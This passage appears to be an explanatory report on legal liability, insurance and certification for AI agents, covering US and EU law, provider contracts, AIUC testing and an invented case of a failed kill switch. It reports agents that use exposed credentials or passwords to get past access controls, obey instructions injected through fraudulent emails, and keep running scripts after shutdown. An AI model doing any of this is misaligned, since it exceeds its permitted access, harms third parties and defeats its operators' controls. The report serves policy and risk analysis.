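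UETA gives some protection against mistakes, but little to a company whose own agent makes one. An individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the agent gave no chance to correct the error and the individual acts promptly. If two companies agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that company can undo the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies, which rarely lets a buyer out of a contract unless the seller knew or should have known about the error, as a shop might if an agent ordered 10,000 computers instead of ten.

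### A tool or an employee?

An employer must usually pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Agency law, which governs people and companies that act on behalf of others, doesn't extend this rule to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The law firm Dickinson Wright concludes that whoever uses the tool is responsible for what it does.

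The idea that a company is liable for whatever its tools do works fairly well for contracts but is too strong for accidents. If a company's crane drops a load on a neighbour's wall, the neighbour usually has to prove that someone was careless. If an employee was careless at the controls, the employer has to pay. But if the crane had no human operator, the neighbour would have to prove that the company was careless in choosing, maintaining or supervising it. Treating an AI agent as a tool can therefore leave an injured party worse off than treating it as an employee.

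In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada suggested that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own wrong answer about fares. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline liable because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The passenger's claim therefore still depended on the airline's own fault. The ruling doesn't bind US courts, although the law firm Dickinson Wright expects them to agree.

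The firm also cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court let a job applicant argue that Workday, a supplier of hiring software, was the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt applies agency law more broadly in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). When people delegate work, whoever does it may know more than they do, use discretion badly, serve someone else's interests or pass the work on. People usually respond by rewarding good results, monitoring the work and punishing disloyalty. Kolt argues that these remedies may fail with software that works very fast, at large scale and in ways people can't easily interpret. The threat of dismissal, for example, doesn't deter software. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support what he terms inclusivity, visibility and liability.

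One objection, from the *Restatement*, is that software can't legally be an agent. This matters less for Kolt's analysis, which can use agency law to identify problems without giving software a new legal status. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic about control in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that the ways programs interact already let people constrain AI agents, perhaps better than rules constrain human ones. They also insist that people remain responsible and that agents shouldn't get legal personhood. Their optimism is justified for an agent whose token allows only hotel searches, but less so for one like the PocketOS agent, which found a token that gave access to a whole account.

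In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin keep the comparison with agency but drop the question of what the software intended. They propose judging the people and companies behind AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care. An injured party could then rely on evidence of what a company did instead of having to prove what a program intended.

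### Negligence and California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new claim and doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The injured party must still prove the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

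Suppose Clara's accounts agent follows instructions in a fraudulent email and deletes a supplier's invoices. In a California court, her employer couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had made the decision alone. It could still argue that the fraudster caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the supplier had carelessly exposed its password. The developer could make similar arguments and blame the employer.

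It may be hard to separate a forbidden argument from a permitted one, because much the same evidence could support either. "The agent did it on its own" is no defence, but "no reasonable company could have predicted this" may help to defeat a negligence claim. Old alerts would help show whether the harm was foreseeable. If the monitor had already flagged the agent twice for obeying instructions in emails, the employer would struggle to call the third time unforeseeable.

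### Hacking laws and the Hawley–Murphy bill

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime, in various circumstances, to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It also allows some victims to sue, typically if they have lost at least $5,000. A break-in by an agent can easily cost that much, but the company running the agent may not have intended the break-in or even known about it. Victims also cannot sue under the Act for negligent software design, which makes it harder to use against a developer.

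Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws, Dickinson Wright reports. The computer-crime law lets owners and lessees of computers or data sue if they suffer a loss, so the nonprofit may first have to show that it qualifies. Florida's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

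On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would address the problem of intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill has three main parts:

- It would apply parts of the CFAA to operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage or loss.
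- It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- It would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence.

The first part is difficult to apply because recklessness normally means that a person knew of a serious risk and ignored it, and software doesn't obviously do either. In a newspaper article before the announcement, Hawley used the term more conventionally, writing that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. On that reading, a court would examine the operator's conduct, and a record of ignored alerts would count against the operator.

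The standard for developers also varies. In his article, Hawley described reckless design and wrote of charging companies that *know* their agents are capable of crimes. Under the announced version, a developer could be liable if it merely had *reason to know*, which is easier to prove. Neither version is strict liability, which would make a developer liable however careful it had been. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) nevertheless describes Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability" at a hearing the day before.

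The bill isn't law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, and on 9 November Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes". Its prospects look uncertain because Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

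### Product liability in the United States and Europe

Hawley compares AI agents to other manufactured goods, whose makers can owe compensation for defects. US courts have begun to accept this comparison for some AI software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed, without deciding whether the company was liable. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products by law, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

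US product-liability law might give a business little help, because it mainly covers injuries and property damage, and courts often refuse claims for purely financial losses. A company whose records an agent deleted would have to persuade a court that the records counted as property or find another way to recover its losses.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's machine or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer that still controls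 the software after the sale can also be liable for a later defect caused by an update or by the lack of a necessary security update.

The directive also lets a claimant who presents facts that make a claim plausible ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or logs. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

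Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If a photo company's agent deletes a customer's family pictures, the customer may have a claim against the agent's manufacturer, unless the pictures can be restored from a backup at no cost. If the agent deletes another company's invoices, that company has no claim under the directive and must use national contract or negligence law. The European Commission had proposed separate rules to help people prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

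### What providers' contracts leave to customers

Dickinson Wright warns that a large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The firm doesn't name the provider, but it is almost certainly Meta. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes a clause under which customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of AI features and their results.

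Those terms never took effect, so they weren't in force when Dickinson Wright published its warning. Meta announced an indefinite delay on 28 October, according to CNA's *Meta delays indefinitely its rollout of new commercial terms after publishers' concerns*. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026) reports that advertisers are already "solely responsible" for checking whether AI-generated content is correct and suitable before they use it. The paused terms would have extended this responsibility to changes that Meta's AI made by itself, even through features Meta had switched on automatically.

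Meta's separate Business AI Terms may matter more for agents. National Law Review reports that they require customers to indemnify Meta, or cover its costs, against claims over their use of Meta's business agents. If an agent on WhatsApp misstates a shop's refund policy, the shop could have to pay both its customer and Meta's lawyers. The Business AI Terms aren't among the four documents listed in Meta's notice of the pause. AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, also added language to its terms making users responsible for their agents' actions in March 2026, days after Meta bought it.

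Posting new terms online doesn't always bind a provider's existing customers. Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) cites *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), in which a US appeals court refused to enforce new terms against a customer who hadn't known about them. A business that received a clear notice and kept using the service would have a weaker argument against the new terms.

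Anthropic's current *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review Claude's output. Each side's liability to the other is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence or a defective product. A customer that paid $4,000 a month could recover at most $48,000. The terms also exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data.

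Anthropic does promise to defend business customers, without that limit, against claims that their authorised use of Claude infringes intellectual property. It makes no such promise about an agent that breaks into a supplier's system. Its consumer terms contain a broader statement of responsibility, under which individual users answer for all "Actions", Anthropic's term for the steps Claude takes for them.

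Companies that sell controls limit their liability too. After a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world in July 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with Delta capped liability in the "single-digit millions", which would be less than 2% of Delta's estimate. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let claims for gross negligence and computer trespass proceed. Courts often refuse to apply a cap to gross negligence, so a customer may be able to recover more, but only after a long lawsuit. Anthropic's cap depends on a single year's fees, and CrowdStrike's came to millions only because Delta was such a large customer.

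Congress could restrict these clauses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", but it hasn't become law either.

These contracts don't bind anyone who didn't agree to them. If an agent damages a supplier's system, the supplier can sue Meta, Anthropic or CrowdStrike without being limited by the caps, provided it has a valid claim. An indemnity can then move the cost back to the customer.

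### A kill switch that fails

In an invented case set in California, Clara's employer runs its accounts agent on a rented model and buys a kill switch from a security vendor. The agent finds a supplier's administrator password in an old email and uses it to log in to the supplier's system.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent writes and starts a script that deletes what it takes to be duplicate invoices, 1,000 a minute |
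| 14:02 | The monitor raises an alert |
| 14:10 | An administrator presses the kill switch, and the control panel shows "stopped" |
| 14:10–15:10 | The switch has blocked only the model, so the script keeps running |
| 15:10 | The supplier notices and shuts the script out |

The supplier loses 70,000 invoices and spends $10 rebuilding each one, or $700,000 in total. The agent's script deletes 10,000 before anyone presses the switch and 60,000 afterwards, so a working switch would have prevented $600,000 of the loss.

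The supplier will probably sue Clara's employer first. If the two companies have an agreement that forbids using other people's passwords, a contract claim is the simplest, because the supplier needn't prove carelessness. In a negligence claim, the supplier would argue that the employer gave the agent too much freedom and never tested the switch on a script. AB 316 bars the employer from arguing in its defence that the agent acted autonomously, but the employer can argue that deleted records are a purely financial loss. It can also blame the supplier for emailing a password.

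A CFAA claim would be harder to prove because nobody at the company meant to break in. The record of the administrator pressing the switch would help show this, and would also be evidence against recklessness under the Hawley–Murphy bill.

Suppose the supplier wins on negligence and the court reduces the award by 20% for its careless email. Clara's employer then tries to recover the money from its own suppliers. It pays the kill-switch vendor $60,000 a year and the model's developer $48,000, and both contracts cap liability at one year's fees:

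| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supplier's loss | $700,000 |
| Reduction for the supplier's own carelessness | −$140,000 |
| Clara's employer owes | $560,000 |
| Most it can recover from the kill-switch vendor | −$60,000 |
| Most it can recover from the model's developer | −$48,000 |
| Cost left with Clara's employer, before any insurance | $452,000 |

Even in the best case, the employer bears 81% of the award. It may recover nothing, since the vendor can argue that a payment to a third party is an indirect loss, which its contract excludes. The switch may also have worked as described, if the manual said that it only blocks the model. A promise in a press release that the switch would end the agent's program might not help the employer, because many contracts provide that only the written agreement counts. A buyer should therefore have the contract state what the switch stops and how quickly.

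The supplier could also avoid the cap by suing the vendor directly. But it would have to show that the vendor owed a duty of care to a company it had never dealt with, and courts are cautious about finding such a duty when the loss is financial. A claim against the model's developer would need evidence that the developer knew about such behaviour and failed to take reasonable precautions. Such evidence could exist, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its own agents used exposed credentials to bypass access controls, according to Dickinson Wright.

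### Does buying a control prove care?

Clara's employer would present the kill switch as proof that it took precautions. The supplier would reply that a company doesn't buy a kill switch unless it expects an agent to go wrong. Both arguments have some merit.

A purchase is only weak evidence of care, because negligence law considers what a company did with its precautions as well as whether it had them. Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) is one way to think about this. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

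```
B < P × L
```

Suppose an annual drill would cost Clara's employer $3,000 and reveal that scripts keep running after the kill switch is used, so that staff could fix the problem. If an incident like this one has a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is 0.02 × $600,000, or $12,000. The drill costs a quarter of that, so skipping it looks careless. Juries rarely do this calculation, and the 2% could be disputed, but the drill would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.5%.

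A company may also be liable if it doesn't buy a control. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugboats had them. So a company can't assume it is safe from liability just because its competitors don't have kill switches either. But radios were a cheap and proven way to get forecasts, so a company could defend its decision not to buy an untested kill switch, especially if it had limited what its agents could access.

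The supplier's argument about foreseeability is sound but adds little, because after the publicity about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company could hardly claim never to have heard of agents breaking into other companies' systems. Internal messages could be stronger evidence against the company than the invoice for the switch. If an engineer had asked in March whether the switch stopped scripts and nobody replied, the supplier could use the question to show that the company knew about this weakness.

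Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, and a similar rule in California, a claimant can't use improvements made after an accident to prove negligence. Clara's employer can therefore replace the failed switch the next day without giving the supplier evidence of fault. The rule doesn't protect precautions the company bought before the accident, so the supplier can ask what the company knew about the first switch and why the company never tested it.

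## Insurance and certification for agents

In the invented case of the failed kill switch, Clara's employer still owed at least $452,000 for the damage its accounts agent did. An insurer might pay this, but only if the employer's policy covers losses caused by AI agents. The employer may struggle to tell whether it does, because insurers wrote many standard policies before agents existed.

### Exclusions in ordinary policies

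A business usually buys separate policies for injury and property damage (general liability), mistakes in its services (errors and omissions) and computer attacks (cyber). If an agent deletes a supplier's invoices using a password it found, the loss could fall under the errors and omissions policy, the cyber policy or neither. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent-AI exposure. The policy neither promises to cover AI nor excludes it, so the insurer and the business may argue over the wording after the loss.

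Insurers dislike silent cover too, because they haven't charged for it. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk as of March 2026. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies agents and sells cover for them, so AIUC benefits if companies worry about their existing policies.

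Some insurers are removing the ambiguity by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional amendments on 1 January 2026 that let an insurer exclude claims "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" from general liability policies. Agents run on generative models, so this wording could easily apply to them. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and fiduciary duties. Leung and colleagues found that it excludes 39 of the 55 kinds of AI risk they checked. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI.

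A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, so Clara's employer has to check its own policy, especially at renewal. If it finds an exclusion, it has to buy separate cover or bear the risk itself. Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, in which over 90% of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Survey answers don't commit companies to buying, but the exclusions do give them a reason to look for a policy that explicitly covers AI.

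### What AIUC certifies

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes the company's plan to combine a standard, audits and liability cover. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports a further $40 million in September 2026, consistent with the roughly €34 million in TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, predicted that insurance for agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. That is about 65 times what Gartner expects companies to spend on securing AI in 2028, so it's best to treat the prediction as a sales pitch.

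The standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements under six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They include looking after passwords and keys, running code in a closed environment and keeping people in charge, according to Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*. Certification works roughly like this:

1. The agent's vendor chooses which agent to certify and picks an auditor that AIUC has accredited.
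2. The auditor collects evidence about the vendor's policies and controls and writes a report.
3. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks and difficult requests. It might try to make the agent ignore its restrictions, invent facts or leak data.
4. If the agent passes, AIUC issues the certificate.
5. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year.

AI runs and analyses the tests, but people make the final check, according to TecnoAndroid and Schellman (2026), the first accredited auditor.

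| Company | What AIUC certified | Announced in 2026 | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Voice agents for customer service and sales | February | More than 5,000 |
| Fieldguide | Agents for audit and advisory firms | May | "Thousands" |
| Lovable | A platform for building software with AI | August | No total given |
| KPMG | aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's own staff | August | More than 900 |

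The test counts come from AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), Fieldguide (2026) and KPMG (2026). Readers can't judge much from these counts without the pass mark and the failure rate, because an agent given 5,000 tests could fail hundreds of them or none. An internal interviewer may also need fewer tests than a voice agent that talks to the public.

By late 2026 AIUC was working with more of the accounting profession. Sensiba, another audit firm, has provisional accreditation. On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, announced a joint assurance certification with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

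### What the policies pay for

ElevenLabs was the first company to use a policy based on AIUC-1. AIUC says it can cover losses when, for example, a voice agent gives a customer wrong information. AIUC also says its policies cover up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Neely describes AIUC's premise that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage. The $50 million limit would cover a quarter of that.

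A certificate doesn't necessarily come with insurance. Stan writes that customers of certified agents are covered through Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of insurers share risks. But AIUC's release says only that certification enabled insurers to offer a policy, and Fieldguide's announcement doesn't mention a policy. A buyer should ask to see the policy, check that it names the buyer as insured, and find out whether other customers share the same limit. ElevenLabs' customers run over three million voice agents. If they all shared a single $50 million limit and one fault affected every agent, the policy would pay about $17 per agent.

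Armilla, another startup, launched insurance through Lloyd's in April 2025 that covers liability for AI errors, such as a chatbot inventing a refund rule. The German company Munich Re has sold a narrower kind of AI insurance, called aiSure, since 2018. If a software company guarantees that its AI will read 95% of invoices correctly and the figure later falls to 85%, aiSure is designed to reimburse the company for what it owes customers under the guarantee.

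| | AIUC | Armilla | Munich Re aiSure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | Harm by an insured agent, such as wrong information or a data leak | Liability for an AI error, such as an invented fact | AI that performs worse than its seller guaranteed |
| Advertised limit | $50 million | $25 million since January 2026 | "Mid-market", with no figure |
| Kinds of AI risk it claims to cover, out of 55 | 44 | 30 | 12 |

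The limits and counts come from Leung and colleagues, who studied public materials, including advertising, rather than signed policies. Many of their 55 categories overlap, so covering 44 of them isn't necessarily better than covering 12. Munich Re might be the best choice for a software company worried about its guarantee.

The exclusions matter more to Clara's employer than the limits, since $25 million is far more than it owes. Insurers have long refused to pay for intentional wrongdoing, and they could argue over whether an agent's use of someone else's password counts as that. Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covers employees' unauthorised use of AI, and several that exclude it, so a company with shadow agents may have no insurance for them. They also found no product that expressly covers the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages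 out, which makes Kyvvu's example of the customer record and the email dangerous. They recommend removing one of the three before relying on insurance.

### How an insurer sets the price

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss and adds a loading for running costs, the capital it must hold for bad years, and the possibility that its estimate is wrong.

```
premium = (chance of loss × size of loss) + loading
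```

If a policy pays out $1 million and has a 1% chance of doing so in a year, the expected loss is $10,000. For house fires, an insurer can estimate that chance from decades of claims, but AI agents have produced few claims so far. Suppose an insurer sells 100 of these policies and pays no claims in the first year. That would happen 37% of the time if the true rate were 1%, but also about 5% of the time if it were 3%. So after a year without claims, the insurer still can't rule out an expected loss of $30,000 per policy.

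Older claims also involve older agents. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that continues, that length will increase about eightfold during a one-year policy. A customer can also switch to another model or give the agent a new tool the day after AIUC's quarterly test.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to fill the gap with test results and records of how much each customer uses its agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly proposes basing loss estimates on agents' observed behaviour, the setting they work in and what their customers stand to lose. This is more promising than waiting years for claims. But a test shows only how often an agent fails in that test, so the insurer still has to estimate how often customers will create the same situation and what each failure will cost.

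AIUC's analysis of public data suggests that agents' underlying models are becoming more reliable. From 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are noisy and that the worst incidents are getting more expensive. Insurers also pay for the total number of incidents, which roughly quadrupled over the two years.

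### When every customer fails at once

Insurance works best when customers have losses at different times. In the example of the 100 policies, each has a limit of $1 million and a 1% yearly chance of a full loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer usually pays for none, one or two in a year. If all 100 customers use the same model and a fault in it hits everyone or no one, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other.

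| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a year with no losses | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than $5 million in a year | About 0.05% | 1% |
| Capital needed | $5 million for all but about one year in 1,900 | $100 million |
| Cost of that capital at 8% a year, per policy | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| Premium before running costs | $14,000 | $90,000 |

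The 8% is an assumed return for the investors who provide the capital. An insurer that also covers ships and houses could use some of the same capital to back those policies, so the real difference would be smaller. But the policy is still much more expensive when failures happen together, even though the expected loss is the same.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns. A model that occasionally invents facts will do so for different customers on different days, but a faulty update or a newly discovered attack could affect everyone at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. If 81 of the 100 policies were divided equally among three models, the failure of one model could cost the insurer $27 million.

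AIUC agrees, in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, that dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour are among the risks of AI. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that arise from failures at the company supplying the model. This protects the insurer but could leave a large gap in the customer's cover, because almost any mistake by an agent can be described as a failure of its model. Clara's employer should ask whether the exclusion covers only widespread failures or also a single bad decision by the model.

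Trout and colleagues say insurers can't enforce such an exclusion without logs that show what caused the loss. The same logs could help a customer prove that its loss had a different cause.

### Will insurers make agents safer?

AIUC argues mainly that an insurer loses money when an agent it covers fails, so it has a reason to find out which safeguards work and require them. Trout and colleagues contrast insurers with firms that only inspect AI, which have no comparable financial stake in being right.

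They also give historical examples. US insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. After anaesthetists' malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists began studying insurance claims together in the mid-1980s to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices got premium reductions of 15–25%, and anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment spread during the same period, so insurers weren't responsible for all of the improvement, but the example shows how studying claims can lead to better practice. This work depended on insurers sharing their claims data, which Trout and colleagues concede AI insurers have little commercial incentive to do.

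The argument also depends on safer customers paying less. Kvist compares certification to airbags, which earn drivers a better rate, and says certified systems "could" get better terms, but Goldman's article gives no figure. AIUC, Armilla and Munich Re don't appear to advertise a discount for a kill switch or a separate agent identity, though a broker may be able to negotiate one. Such a discount might not be worth much. In the invented case, Clara's employer pays $60,000 a year for its kill switch, so even getting its $14,000 policy free wouldn't cover the cost. The employer would need to value the switch mainly for the harm it prevents.

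The security executive Lenny Zeltser is more sceptical in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He compares AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an audit of general security controls that business customers often ask their software suppliers for. SOC 2 has suffered because auditors compete for repeat business by promising a "fast and easy" process. AIUC-1 could have the same problem because vendors choose their auditor. They also choose what to certify, since the standard doesn't define "AI agent". A vendor could certify a cautious customer-service agent and sell a riskier one under the same brand.

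Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that claims on badly tested agents would cost AIUC money. That is a reasonable answer if AIUC bears a substantial share of the losses. But Leung and colleagues classify AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers usually bear most of the losses. Those insurers could stop working with AIUC after a bad year, so it still has a reason to test agents well. A buyer could ask how much of each claim AIUC pays itself.

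The AICPA oversees SOC 2, so its involvement could help if it takes over accrediting the auditors, but it wouldn't remove the conflict in AIUC's testing. A buyer should check which agent, tools and model version the certificate covers, and ask for the latest quarterly results. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent than anaesthesia. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that cyber insurers have struggled for years with scarce data, correlated losses and annual questionnaires that customers fill in themselves. A strict insurer can also lose customers to a competitor that asks fewer questions. The easiest response for insurers is to offer low limits and many exclusions, which protects them without making agents safer. AIUC tests agents quarterly, which is better than using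 a questionnaire, but it hasn't yet shown that certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones.

### The proposal for compulsory cover

Insurance can't improve the practices of a company that doesn't buy it. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that legal and technology experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel on 13 October 2026 discussed making insurance for catastrophic AI risks compulsory. The proposal would draw on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents, which has combined private insurance with limits on liability since 1957. Today operators of large reactors must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy pays, all of them contribute to a shared fund.

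A similar system for AI would guarantee some money if a developer couldn't pay for a disaster. It would also keep reckless companies from saving money by going without insurance. But panellists pointed out that AI changes quickly, which makes the risk hard to price, and that different companies' systems may share vulnerabilities. A shared fund works less well if the companies backing it all face claims at once. The nuclear fund can also call on the owners of more than 90 reactors, whereas only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models.

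The liability cap would also be controversial, because victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above it. Trout and colleagues think some public role of this kind is unavoidable. They expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for disasters costing more than $50 billion, and suggest a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, with government support for the largest losses. These measures would be of little help to Clara's employer, which needs ordinary cover for a loss of less than half a million dollars.

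## Whether the controls work: rules, tests and incidents

Neither a certificate nor an insurance policy shows that a kill switch will work when needed. For most businesses, there is also no official rule in force that the switch has to meet. The main official texts on shutting AI down address developers of large models or makers of high-risk systems, but a typical customer for these products runs agents on somebody else's model.

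| Text | Whom it addresses | What it asks for | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | A way to halt the system in a safe state | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Guide from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents | Ten practices, including rapid shutdown | Voluntary |
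| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from agencies in five countries | Organisations that build or run agents | More than 100 recommendations | Voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies behind the largest commercial models | The ability to slow or stop a model, and obedience to federal orders | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models | A kill switch that the seller controls | One senator blocked a fast-track attempt |
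| California's recommendations | Large AI developers | Verified shutdown procedures, and obedience to state orders | Not law |

### The EU's stop button

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but Ana's flight agent and Clara's accounts agent probably wouldn't.

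A kill switch can fail to meet this requirement. If it stops an agent after the agent has taken a customer's money but before it has issued the ticket, the agent has halted, but not in a safe state. A switch that blocks the model but leaves a script running may not have halted the system at all.

Article 14 of the Act did not yet require a safe halt when JetStream launched its switch, although JetStream said the Act "now requires" one and Help Net Security carried the claim. The duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August, six days after the launch, but the EU had just postponed it. It now starts on 2 December 2027, about sixteen months after the launch, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as lifts.

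JetStream also cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. NIST's framework recommends mechanisms for deactivating a system that departs from its intended use. But both are voluntary, so JetStream had better evidence of where regulators were heading than of existing requirements.

### Government guidance

The October guide from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI. CISA said the guide was particularly for unreleased agents running with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices can also apply to companies that deploy agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

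An operator that followed the guide would build ways to terminate agents quickly. After an incident, it would automatically shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials they had accessed. Before restarting, it would confirm that the shutdown mechanism worked and check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A business could follow these steps without training its own model.

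The guide's definition of an incident is less useful to a business. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that get around its operator's controls. The guide treats actions caused by an attacker's prompt injection as instructed, so they don't count as incidents. This helps a laboratory find out whether a model misbehaves on its own. But Clara's employer needs to stop her agent from changing suppliers' bank details whether it misread her request or obeyed a fraudulent email.

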